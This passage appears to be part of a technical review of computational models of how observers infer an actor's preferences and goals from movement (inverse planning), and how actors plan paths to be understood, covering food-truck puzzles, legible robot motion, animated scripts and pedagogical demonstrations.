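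Wang and colleagues use more trucks and infer only preferences. In their example, Alice watches Bob walk through a five-by-five grid with four parking spots. Each day, four of the five trucks come and park at random. Bob can see only the eight cells around him, and walls block some of those. He ranks the trucks without ties or cycles, and his ranking doesn't change from day to day. Alice sees his whole path and has to infer his ranking from it.

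W, X, Y and Z are the trucks that came, and N is the one that didn't. The study uses M for W, but M stands for the likelihood matrix here. Alice starts by treating all 120 rankings of the five trucks as equally likely. The study's 487 puzzles come in three types.

In the 283 **intermediate** puzzles, Bob sees X, walks on, finds W and eats there, with two spots still unexplored. Those spots could hold any two of Y, Z and N. Bob passed up X, and he would have kept looking if he preferred Y, Z or N to W, so W is his favourite of the five. The other four could be in any order, which leaves 24 possible rankings.

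In the 86 **Last** puzzles, Bob sees X, Z and W, then reaches Y and eats there. He prefers Y to the three trucks he passed, but he would also eat there if N were his favourite and he had run out of places to look. This leaves 30 rankings, 24 with Y first and six with N first and Y second. If Bob explores the spots in random order, all 30 make his path equally probable, so N has a 20% chance of holding each of the five ranks. Those were also the chances before he set out, so Alice has learned nothing about N's rank.

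In one of the 118 **previsited** puzzles, Bob sees X, Z, Y and W, then walks back to Z. He must have left Z hoping for something better. His return shows that he prefers Z to X, Y and W, so he must have been hoping for N, the only option he hadn't seen. N therefore ranks first and Z second, which leaves six possible orders for X, Y and W.

Alice learns the most from the last path, and her inference depends on a truck that neither of them saw. The path has the same shape as the student's return to the Korean truck, and it is the type that people in the 2024 study got wrong most often.

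### One term for the favourite, one for the missing truck

The likelihood matrix turns these arguments into numbers. With *d* for the route and *h* for a ranking,

$$M(d,h) \propto \sum_{k=1}^{|d|-1} \big[\varphi^{+}(d_{0:k},h) + \varphi^{-}(d_{0:k},h)\big]\, e^{-\beta k}$$

where *d₀:ₖ* is the path up to step *k*. Both φ terms are either 0 or 1.

- φ⁺ marks what a choice favours. It is 1 if Bob is at a truck, has not already passed over all four, and the ranking puts that truck first.
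- φ⁻ draws on what the search has eliminated. It is 1 if Bob is at a truck, has seen all four, and the ranking puts N first and that truck second.

In this formula, β measures urgency and is separate from the softmax parameter. A large positive value makes the early steps count most. Alice sees the whole route before answering, so Wang and colleagues set β to minus infinity, which in effect makes only the final position count. Otherwise, a truck that Bob only crossed on his way would count as a possible favourite.

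| Path | Rankings from φ⁺ | Rankings from φ⁻ | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate, ending at W | 24 with W first | None | 24 |
| Last, ending at Y | 24 with Y first | 6 with N first, Y second | 30 |
| Previsited, ending at Z | None | 6 with N first, Z second | 6 |

Wang and colleagues also set the cost sensitivity α to zero, assuming that Bob looks for his favourite however far he has to walk. The value of α has no effect at order 1, because the route prior first enters the chain at order 2, but the assumption behind it matters inside φ⁺. If walking were costly, Bob might stop at W because it was good enough, even if he preferred Y or N. The early stop would then be evidence that W is his favourite, but would no longer prove it.

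Baker and colleagues' NoCost results suggest that people don't normally assume walking takes no effort when they infer a walker's preferences. That assumption is better understood as a rule of the 2024 puzzle, which gives each path a definite set of answers.

The 2024 likelihood also has no planner. The 2017 model computes what a student with given beliefs and tastes would do, while φ⁺ and φ⁻ encode the conclusions directly. This makes the calculation simple but doesn't allow for mistakes by the actor. Suppose Bob's favourite is X, and he absent-mindedly walks past it, sees the other three trucks and comes back. The true ranking gets a likelihood of zero, and Alice becomes certain that he was hoping for N. Higher-order reasoning won't help her, because a zero stays zero at every later step of the chain.

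### Walkers who blunder

With softmax choice, the actor plans perfectly and makes mistakes only because each step may be a little random. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether observers also expect other kinds of mistakes.

In their first experiment, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. On one path, the agent uses its key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would fail. A perfect planner who wanted the red gem would never have wasted the key, so at that moment the softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one still reachable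 without a key.

Alanqary and colleagues replaced the perfect planner with one that plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that part of the plan and then plans again. It can also take unintended actions. In a second experiment, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five listed words, and the model also allows the agent to confuse its goal with a similar one. When the agent stacked "paer", people took it for a misspelling of "pear", but the softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

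The new model correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 people). But simpler models did slightly better on the maze paths with plain missteps, and some also did slightly better on planning mistakes with the blocks. Those mistakes took only a move or two to undo, so random error could account for them. The evidence against softmax choice therefore comes from mistaken goals and from the planning mistakes in the maze, where the softmax model did much worse than the new one, both when the agent got stuck for good and when it could still turn back for a key.

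Observers can notice that an actor made a mistake without being able to say what it was. People who were asked about the block stackers noticed a mistake 70% of the time when there was one, but they correctly identified unintended moves only 20% of the time.

These experiments measure what observers expect of walkers, not how well walkers plan. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, inverse planning could be a good model of how observers reason but a poor model of how actors behave.

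### Goals that nobody listed

Alice knows the five trucks in advance, but a real observer often has to think of the possible goals before weighing them. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list of possible goals from the block-stacking task. The goal could be any three- to eight-letter English word that the blocks could spell, so there were between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks.

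At each step, the model proposes a few words based on the letters already stacked, tests them against the agent's actions, and keeps the best. Suppose the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", and the model proposes "pink". Then the agent puts "t" on top of "p". The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but an agent spelling that word would not have covered the "p", so inverse planning discards the guess.

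A hundred people typed guesses as the towers grew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how far each model's distribution of guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The guess-and-check model scored 0.35, exact inference over every possible word 0.31, and guessing without checking at most 0.32. The overlap between two halves of the human sample was 0.44. The margins between models are small, and the researchers had tuned the models to the same measure. But the best version of the guess-and-check model tracked only two candidate words at a time, and it also came closest to how much people's guesses varied. Like people, it could get stuck on a word that the early moves wrongly suggested. Exact inference avoids this mistake by evaluating hundreds of words at once, so it seems too good at the task to describe how people do it.

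An older result supports the same conclusion. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) had people guess which product an agent was collecting parts for. The predictions of full inverse planning correlated with their answers at 0.765 overall, but the fit got worse as the tasks became more complex.

The approach can still work when tasks are complex. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 60 people judged the goals and next actions of someone building structures out of blocks. A planning-based model correlated with their answers at 0.88, significantly better than the alternatives, which included simple heuristics.

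Neither food-truck model accounts for the time an observer spends watching. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), people looking for an amulet could watch an expert before setting off themselves. When the expert's path would soon reveal the location, they watched a few steps and left. The predictions of a model that weighed the expected information against the time spent watching had a correlation of 0.94 with how long people watched, and 0.91 when the expert might be looking for any of three things.

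### Lunch for two

Bob eats alone, and so does the student. If two people walk to the Mexican truck and take bites from the same burrito, onlookers will conclude that they like burritos, and also that they are probably a couple or close friends. A model whose only costs are steps and effort cannot draw the second conclusion. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add a cost for it. They treat the relationship as part of the surroundings, like a wall, which makes some actions more costly than others:

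$$\text{discomfort}(a) = \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

*I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 (formal) to 1 (intimate). An action's risk is how much it exposes two people to each other, for instance through saliva. γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. An action's utility is its value to the pair minus effort and discomfort, with a separate weight on each of the three terms. The pair chooses by softmax, as if it were one planner, and the observer inverts this model to draw inferences from the pair's choice.

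In an invented example, two people are equally likely to be colleagues or a couple, and eating a burrito is worth 3 to them. Biting from the same burrito reduces that value by 2 for colleagues, who find it uncomfortable, but not for a couple. They could also cut it with a knife, or leave without eating, which is worth 0. If a knife is at hand and takes no effort to use, colleagues bite from the same burrito 11% of the time and a couple 49%, so seeing them do it raises the probability that they are a couple to 81%. If the effort of fetching a knife reduces the value of cutting by 3, colleagues bite from the same burrito 58% of the time and a couple 91%. Seeing them do it then raises the probability only to 61%, because they may be sharing partly to avoid fetching the knife.

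Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. Participants read short stories in which a pair declined to share something, shared it carefully, or shared it in the riskier way. They gave ratings before and after learning what the pair did, and the models had to predict the change.

In Study 1, participants knew the relationship and judged how much the pair wanted the food. They took sharing as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food when the two were on formal terms, and declining to share as stronger evidence of indifference when they were intimates. In Study 2, participants knew how much the pair wanted the food and judged the relationship. Risky sharing suggested intimacy, but less so when the pair badly wanted the food or the careful alternative was difficult. Study 3 replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as borrowing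 a chapstick, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries, and the same patterns appeared. In one version of each study, participants also had to judge the physical situation, such as whether there were utensils nearby.

The observer in such stories also has to imagine what else the pair could have done. Chen and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, propose the alternatives and score each for effort, risk and how well it met the pair's goal, but they still calculated the inference explicitly.

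The full model's predictions correlated with people's average changes at 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988 in the three studies. Weights fitted only to the food stories predicted the other stories almost as well, with a correlation of 0.977. This is good evidence that discomfort works similarly across quite different kinds of contact.

The comparison with simpler models is more mixed. A model without discomfort cannot infer a relationship, so it was bound to fail in Study 2. Study 1 and the half of Study 3 in which participants knew the relationship are a fairer test, because both models could answer there. In the preregistered analysis, which scored predictions of individual answers, the full model had no clear advantage in two of those three experiments, the ones where participants judged desire and the physical situation together. It gained a clear advantage only after Chen and colleagues examined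 the errors and gave extra weight to alternatives that bore on the question. They also made the correlation of averages their main measure, although they had preregistered the prediction of individual answers as the main measure. The averages clearly show the effect of relationships. Individual answers were much noisier, and differences between stories and conditions accounted for 24% to 50% of their variation.

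Treating the pair as one planner suits a question about "their relationship", but it cannot represent a colleague who takes a bite of the burrito only because refusing would be awkward.

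## How does an actor choose a path for an observer to read?

The student looking for a food truck wanted lunch and did not care what an observer concluded. Carol, at order 2, wants David to reach a particular conclusion, so she plans her walk around his inverse planning, which is called inverse inverse planning. Models of this mostly agree on how David reasons. They differ more on how soon he has to reach the answer and on what limits how much Carol exaggerates.

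### Showing and doing

A cook alone in the kitchen washes their hands after touching raw chicken and gets on with dinner. A cook teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees the washing. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model the difference with calculations that correspond to orders 0, 1 and 2. Someone who is just doing a task picks each step by softmax choice. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps along a path *j* and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function *R*, which specifies what each place is worth to the actor. Someone who is showing the task picks a path by what the observer would infer from it:

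$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\lambda}}$$

The exponent λ plays the same role as the greediness parameter in the transport problem. At λ = 1, the formula is order 2 of the chain with equal route priors.

The formula omits the actor's own reward, so a demonstrator in this model cares only about the observer's belief. To keep the paths sensible, the model excludes paths above a maximum length and paths that someone just doing the task would almost never take.

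One prediction is that demonstrators will sometimes walk in circles. Suppose a step toward the goal is twice as likely from someone who wants that goal as from someone who wants another, and the step back is equally unlikely from both. Each round trip then doubles the odds that the demonstrator wants that goal. After three round trips, an observer who started at 50% is 89% sure of the goal, even though the demonstrator is back where they began.

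In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them according to how well the partner did. People could reach one goal by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also looked like heading for another goal in the lower right corner, so the model predicted that people showing a partner the way would go up first.

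For this goal and a similar one, the showing group took the more informative path on average in 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 in the doing group. They did so even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. For the goal in the corner, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the showing group swerved more often on the way (0.83 of 3 trials, against 0.26). Ho and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the paths. They suggest that people may swerve to emphasise that they are now heading straight for the goal, a signal their model does not include.

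The second experiment, with 58 people, gave demonstrators more to communicate. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, white tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a reward. The showing group knew that somebody would watch their path and then cross a different grid with the same colours. Someone just doing the task can take any safe route to the yellow tile, but a demonstrator has a reason to step on every safe colour and to choose safe coloured tiles over white ones, because everyone already knows that white is safe.

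People did both. After reaching their first coloured tile, the showing group spent 87% of their steps on coloured tiles, compared with 82% for the doing group, and spread their visits more evenly over the colours. The showing group also made the loops. They returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group.

Both groups won about the same number of points. The game had no penalty for extra steps on safe tiles, so the results provide little evidence of how much people would give up to be understood.

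Ho and colleagues also fitted both models to the paths. The ordinary planner described the doing group better, and the showing model described the showing group better. The showing model has more adjustable parameters, but that can't fully explain its better fit to the showing group, because it fit the doing group worse than the ordinary planner did. The showing group wasn't just moving more randomly either, since the ordinary planner could have matched that with a higher randomness setting.

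A standard learning algorithm also recovered the tiles' values more accurately from the showing paths, although it assumes that the person is merely doing the task. In the chain, this means an observer at order 1 does better with an actor at order 2 without knowing that the actor is showing anything. The path still leads to the yellow tile, but it also communicates. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later described demonstration in general as an ordinary act with communication added.

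### Directing a robot and a piece of cheese

Ho's demonstrators are judged on what the observer believes at the end, but a film audience forms opinions throughout. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) treat an animator as choosing characters' actions based on the inferences viewers will draw at each moment.

The main example takes place in a kitchen laid out as a grid, adapted from a 2009 study by Tomer Ullman and others. A cube of cheese wants to reach either a pink tile or a green one, but its moves succeed only 60% of the time. A robot can push the cheese and move a table that blocks its way. The robot may want to reach one of the tiles itself, or neither. It also has an attitude toward the cheese, ρ, which can be −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3. The robot receives ρ times the cheese's reward, so a positive value makes it helpful and a negative one makes it hostile.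 That gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 hypotheses about what the two characters want.

Having a helpful robot just act on its goals isn't a good way to show viewers that it is helpful. In one such animation, the cheese gets to the pink tile by itself and the robot goes to the green one. The robot would have helped if the cheese had needed it, but a viewer cannot tell this robot from one that doesn't care, and the inverse planner is also uncertain.

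Chandra and colleagues therefore search for a script σ, the full sequence of moves, that maximises

$$f_{\text{help}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\rho > 0 \mid \sigma_{1:t})$$

This score adds up the viewer's belief at each time step that the robot is helpful, given what has happened so far. Before anything moves, the belief is 40%, because two of the five attitudes are helpful. In a 15-step script, a belief that jumps to 90% at the first step and stays there scores 13.5. A belief that stays at 40% for ten steps and then reaches 100% scores only 9, even though the viewer ends up more certain.

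The program tries 500 random starting positions and builds a script from each, one step at a time, keeping the continuation with the best score so far. This is the simplest form of beam search, which can also keep several partial scripts at once. In the best script for helping, the cheese starts toward the pink tile, the robot pushes it the rest of the way, and the robot then steps back. In a script for hindering, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks its way to the green tile without ever standing on that tile, so nobody can think the robot wanted the tile for itself.

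Other objectives produce different kinds of scenes. For a plot twist, the sum rewards the belief that the robot is helpful during the first half and the belief that it is hostile during the second. The program found a script in which the robot pushes the cheese onto the pink tile and then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against the wall. For dramatic irony, the objective rewards scripts in which the robot would look helpful if the cheese wanted pink, but the audience can clearly tell that the cheese wants green.

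An optimiser will exploit any assumption built into the observer model. It might have the characters do things that no sensible character would do, as long as those actions score well on its objective. Chandra and colleagues therefore gave their simulated viewer the extra hypothesis that a character is moving at random, and added a reward for characters seeming rational. They also penalised scripts in which the cheese's moves succeed at a rate far from 60%, since the program chooses whether those moves succeed as well as the moves themselves.

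In a test of the method, 98 people judged the robot's attitude from animations. Each method produced 20 animations of each attitude. Viewers could answer that the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that the animation was unclear.

| Intended attitude | Recognised with inverse inverse planning | Recognised with ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
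| Indifference | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary planning conveys indifference well, largely because its characters often have nothing to do with each other. The gap for helping is enormous, partly because the ordinary planner had to act in a random scene, while the optimiser could choose the starting positions, the cheese's behaviour and how chance events turned out, as well as the robot's moves. The experiment shows that a director who models the audience can convey helpfulness. Carol controls only her own movements, and the experiment leaves open how much an actor could convey in a scene they didn't choose.

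The second experiment is closer to acting. A hopping lamp drags a box up a hill, and the box is either light or five times as heavy. Chandra and colleagues trained a separate controller to pull each box, and the simulated viewer judged the weight by comparing the lamp's movements with what each controller would do. The researchers then adjusted the movements of a lamp pulling the light box to make the viewer as confident as possible that the box was heavy, so the lamp appeared to struggle.

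Thirty-five people watched pairs of these animations and said which box was heavier. They picked a truly heavy box over a light one 97% of the time. They judged the mimed box heavier than an identical light box 95.7% of the time, and heavier than the truly heavy box 68.6% of the time. The objective rewarded confidence in "heavy" over "light" and did not limit the lamp to the amount of struggle that a heavy box really causes. The method also did not depend on the message being true.

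### Robots that exaggerate

Someone clearing a table beside a robot needs to know which bottle it is reaching for before its hand gets there. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes two properties of motion that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can quickly work it out. A straight reach is usually the most predictable, but if two bottles stand close together, an onlooker can't quickly tell which one the robot is reaching for.

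To score legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa average the observer's belief in the true goal *G*\* over the motion, giving more weight to the beginning:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{motion up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

Apart from the weights, this is the sum that Chandra and colleagues used. The observer's belief comes from inverse planning. If the hand started at *S* and is now at *Q*,

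$$P(G \mid \text{motion so far}) \propto e^{\,V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}\, P(G)$$

where *V_G* is the lowest cost of reaching *G* from a given point. The observer asks how much progress the hand has made toward each goal. The planner starts from the straight reach and changes it a little at a time, always in the direction that raises the score. The hand ends up bending away from the wrong bottle. Animators have long exaggerated movements like this, but nobody told the program about exaggeration.

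Exaggerating a path doesn't always make the actor's goal clearer. When three goals sit side by side, the most legible path to the middle one is straight ahead, because a bend to either side would suggest one of the other goals.

Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals and the cost function they use, moving farther out to the side always raises the score a little more, so the motion can become arbitrarily roundabout. This happens because the cost of the motion so far is the same under every goal, so it cancels when the observer's probabilities are made to add up to one. The observer therefore trusts the direction of a wild detour completely, however inefficient the detour is for reaching either bottle. Adding a loop has no lasting effect, because the observer's belief depends only on where the hand is now. A person might instead decide that the robot is broken or has some other goal.

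Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to cap the cost of the motion, and they call the permitted range a trust region. They tested seven caps on 297 people, who watched a video of a dot moving toward one of two goals and stopped it when they knew which one. A cap of 40 gave the best results. Dragan and Srinivasa expected higher caps to reduce the score, but raising the cap as far as 320 did not reduce it significantly. People either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so the measure missed any confusion in between. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half. They were more confident at 40 than at 320, and at 320 they were more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. Chandra and colleagues added this kind of hypothesis to their simulated viewer.

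An earlier test with 432 people compared a straight motion with a legible one for a dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. The legible motions led to faster correct answers, but the effect was small. Their average score was 6.75, against 5.73 for the straight motions and 2.5 for random guessing. For HERB, the straight reach was not the more predictable one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each gave a different answer. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to come in from the side so that its big hand wouldn't knock over the other object. A robot that is wrong about what people expect cannot depart from their expectations in an informative way.

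The same score is still used. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates it, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) builds on it for motion seen by several observers, including motion that is deliberately hard to read. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still measures legibility and predictability separately, because exaggerating a motion can make it more legible but less predictable.

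A model can also restrain the actor without capping total cost. In *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2022), an agent fetching fruit replaces its usual action with a more legible one only if doing so raises the observer's belief enough to justify the cost.

### Four ways to a restaurant

Carol's puzzle in the 2024 study combines these demands. She stands on a five-by-five grid with some walls and two restaurants, X and Y, and she prefers X. She is told to show this as early and unambiguously as possible while keeping the walk short. She knows that David is cooperative and understands hints. Wang and colleagues adapted the task from Chandra and colleagues but offer four ready-made routes to choose from, partly because GPT-4 was poor at planning routes on a grid. The study has 500 puzzles, with the routes listed in random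 order.

Wang and colleagues associate each route with some of four abilities. Rationality is choosing actions that serve one's goal well, and perspective switching is seeing a situation as someone else does. Counterfactual reasoning is imagining what would have happened after a different choice, and cognitive flexibility is adapting to circumstances.

| Route | What Carol does | Abilities it is said to reveal |
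|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Takes the shortest way to X | Rationality |
| Avoidant | Keeps away from Y, at the price of a longer walk | Rationality, perspective switching, counterfactual reasoning |
| Reversed | Goes to Y first, then leaves it for X | The same three as Avoidant |
| Hybrid | Steps away and back early on, then goes to X | All four |

The Hybrid route is meant to show David quickly that Carol isn't going to the nearer restaurant, with very little extra walking. In two of the four puzzle types, the route crosses a square twice, like the loops of Ho's demonstrators. In the other two, it has no loop. Within each pair, the route passes close to Y in one type but not in the other.

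The last column of the table is an interpretation of the routes, and nobody measured these abilities separately. Avoidant and Reversed also have the same entry in that column, although they differ in what the instructions ask for. The Reversed route makes Carol's goal clear once she turns away from Y, but until then David has good reason to think she is going there.

The model turns the instructions into numbers with four parameters. The cost sensitivity α and the urgency β, which were fixed for the food trucks, can now vary. The colouring parameter θ and the leaving pulse δ are new, and they shape the signals in the likelihood matrix:

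$$M(d,h) \propto \sum_{k=1}^{|d|-1}\left[e^{-\theta\, \ell_h(d_k)} + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}(d_{k-1} \text{ is the other restaurant})\right] e^{-\beta k}$$

Here |*d*| is the length of the route, *dₖ* is Carol's position at step *k*, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At β = 0 every step counts equally, and at β = 0.69 each step counts half as much as the one before.

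- **θ, the colouring parameter,** controls how much a position says about each restaurant. A recursive colouring of the map gives every square a level ℓ for each restaurant, and each additional level multiplies the signal by *e*^(−θ). If that factor is 0.3, a difference of three levels shrinks the signal to 3%. If it is 0.99, the signal hardly changes.
- **δ, the leaving pulse,** is a bonus for the step on which Carol walks away from the other restaurant. An ordinary step adds at most 1 before the urgency weighting, so a pulse of 100 outweighs everything else on a short walk unless urgency is high.

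Urgency works differently here than in the robot's score. Dragan and Srinivasa compute the observer's belief at every moment and average the results, so each moment when David believes the wrong thing lowers the route's score. Wang and colleagues add up the signals first and draw one inference from the total. Reversed can therefore win, because a strong late signal can make up for a misleading start.

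A made-up puzzle shows how α and β affect Carol's choice of route. To keep the arithmetic short, each route has only one early and one late signal about each restaurant.

| Route | Steps | Early signal for X / Y | Late signal for X / Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Avoidant | 8 | 6 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Reversed | 6 | 1 / 3 | 20 / 1 |

If urgency is so high that only the early signals count, the column for X adds up to 11 and the column for Y to 6. After Hybrid, David compares 3/11 with 1/6 and assigns X a probability of 0.62. He assigns it 0.35 after Shortest, 0.77 after Avoidant and 0.15 after Reversed. Carol multiplies each of these probabilities by the route prior and rescales the results to get her order-2 route probabilities.

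| α | Signals that count | Shortest | Hybrid | Avoidant | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early only | 19% | 33% | **40%** | 8% |
| 0.2 | Early only | 29% | **34%** | 28% | 8% |
| 0.5 | Early only | **48%** | 31% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.2 | Both equally (β = 0) | 20% | 22% | 21% | **37%** |

When walking carries no penalty, Carol takes the longest and clearest route. As the penalty grows, she switches to Hybrid and then to Shortest. If she is in no hurry, she prefers Reversed because of the late signal she gives by turning her back on Y. In the example puzzle where Wang and colleagues obtained all four routes, they likewise varied only α and β, setting *e*^(−θ) to 0.99 and δ to 100. They then estimated the parameters from the choices of people and of GPT-4, which leaned toward Shortest and Reversed.

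The third row complicates the claim that Shortest reveals only rationality. In that row, Carol has worked out exactly what David would conclude from each route and has decided that being understood isn't worth the extra steps. Her instructions are to be early, clear and quick, but they don't specify how many steps a clearer message is worth.

α is that exchange rate. An extra step is worthwhile if it multiplies David's belief by at least *e*^α, which at α = 0.2 means raising it by 22%, for instance from 50% to 61%. Since his belief cannot go above 100%, there is a limit to how long a detour Carol will prefer. If the direct route leaves him 50% sure, then at this α she won't prefer a detour of more than three extra steps. Any positive α therefore rules out endless exaggeration, so this model doesn't need a separate trust region.

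### Picking in proportion or picking the best

In the second row, Carol takes Hybrid most often, but only 34% of the time, because the chain has her choose each route in proportion to David's belief times the route prior. Chandra's program and Dragan and Srinivasa's planner always use the best path they can find, so they would take Hybrid every time. Ho's exponent λ covers the range between these two rules, since a larger λ concentrates the choice on the most convincing path. Raising all the weights in the second row to the tenth power would make Carol take Hybrid 74% of the time.

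An actor who chooses routes in proportion to the observer's belief communicates poorly when there are many options. Suppose one route would make David 95% sure and twenty others would leave him 50% sure. A proportional actor takes the good route only 9% of the time, because the other twenty outnumber it. An actor with λ = 10 takes it 97% of the time. The problem is small in a puzzle with four routes, but the kitchen has 25 pairs of moves at each of 15 steps, or about 10²¹ scripts from a single starting position. An animator who sampled scripts in proportion to the viewer's belief would hardly ever get a clear scene.

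Under the proportional rule, an actor also barely favors an excellent signal over a good one. If one route gives David 90% confidence and another 99%, the actor chooses the second only 1.1 times as often as the first. An actor should favor the second route much more strongly when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

People seem to fall somewhere in the middle. Ho's demonstrators took the more informative path in about 61% of the trials that offered one, while an actor who always chose the best signal would have taken it every time. But that average could come from people who each vary their route, or from a mix of people who always signal and people who rarely think of it. Only the first case would support a rule that makes each person's choices probabilistic.

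Optimising makes the actor depend more heavily on the model of the observer. The search favours paths where the predicted belief is highest, and some of those paths score well only because the model is wrong about people. The dot that viewers thought wanted neither goal swung so far out because the model scored that path highly.

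## What happens when the observer knows the actor is performing, or the two do not share assumptions?

So far David has mostly read Carol's walk as an ordinary trip to lunch, even when she planned it for him. At order 3 he knows she is performing, so her staying on the main road is stronger evidence against a burger. With equal route priors, his belief in the burger restaurant falls to roughly 30%, compared with 43% at order 1. If she takes the side street, his belief rises to only about 75%, compared with 84%, because coffee drinkers also take that street more often at order 2.

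In this example, knowing that Carol is performing helps David only slightly. Averaged over both kinds of customer, he assigns the truth a probability of 55% when she ignores him, 59% when she performs without his knowing it, and 60% when he knows. Most of the gain comes from her performing, and experiments with people found a similar imbalance.

### Reading a demonstration as a demonstration

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, went back to the game with coloured tiles, in which some players only had to reach the goal and others also had to show a partner which colours were safe. Their earlier model of showing left out the demonstrator's own points. The new one gives a demonstrator in situation *i* a reward at each step of

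$$R_{\text{show}} = R_i + \kappa\,\big[b_{t+1}(i) - b_t(i)\big]$$

Here *R_i* is the points for the step, *b_t(i)* is a naive observer's belief in the truth at step *t*, and κ sets how many points a gain in that belief is worth. The naive observer (order 1) judges how likely each step would be if the actor were just playing, while a sophisticated observer (order 3) assumes the actor is collecting this combined reward.

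*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes instrumental planning, which aims at effects on the world, from belief-directed planning, which also aims at effects on the observer's mind. Belief-directed planning always fits a player's moves at least as well, because it includes instrumental planning as the special case where the observer doesn't matter. With its three extra parameters, chance alone would improve the fit by about 3 points per player on the usual likelihood-ratio scale.

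| Task | Players who were just playing | Players who were showing a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured tiles | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Jumping tiles (described below) | 4.5 | 32.4 |

Both papers report the same test, in which two groups of observers judged 464 paths through the coloured tiles. The instructions told one group only that they would watch a partner. The other group also learned that the partner knew about them and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Two people from each group judged each path.

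The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the player had been showing, and 1.14 times as high when the observer believed that the player was showing. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 78% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

The instruction also seemed to help about as much with paths from players who had not been showing anything, since Ho and colleagues found no interaction between the two effects. An instruction that only made people watch more carefully would produce the same result. Ho and colleagues' simulated observers showed the same general pattern, so the result fits the model, but it is weak evidence that people were reasoning at order 3.

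The second task gives stronger evidence about the demonstrators. Green tiles sometimes carried a player over the next tile, three times in four in "strong" rounds and one time in four in "weak" rounds. Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile. Demonstrators won or lost 50 points depending on whether their partner could tell which kind of round it was.

A demonstrator can jump repeatedly and let the partner count the outcomes. The demonstrator can also jump toward a red tile, which would be foolish if the green tiles were weak, but this only works on a partner who asks what the jumper expected. Simulated demonstrators who planned for a partner that only counted outcomes jumped more than ordinary players but did not take more risks. Human demonstrators did both, making 0.71 more jumps per round than people who were just playing, with about 2.7 times the odds that a given jump was risky.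 So people will accept a possible loss to make themselves understood, which the coloured tiles had not required of them.

When 320 new people watched these rounds, the demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling people they were watching a demonstration made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that being told could add little because observers had only two possibilities to tell apart, compared with eight combinations of safe colours in the first task.

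Studies of children have found larger effects. In a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, an adult who was tidying up put a magnetic block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult either dropped the block as if by accident and said "Oops!", placed it deliberately without comment, or told the child to watch before placing it. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had been told to watch tried much harder to pick up clips with them than those in the other two groups, which did not detectably differ from each other. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

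The order-3 model can explain this. A naive observer would treat putting a block on paperclips as noise, whether or not the adult meant to do it, because it has nothing to do with tidying up. A child who thinks the adult is showing something can explain the action and also conclude that the adult considers the magnetism worth knowing about. Ho and colleagues fitted this account to existing results, so it shows that the model can produce the pattern but does not show that the model would have predicted it.

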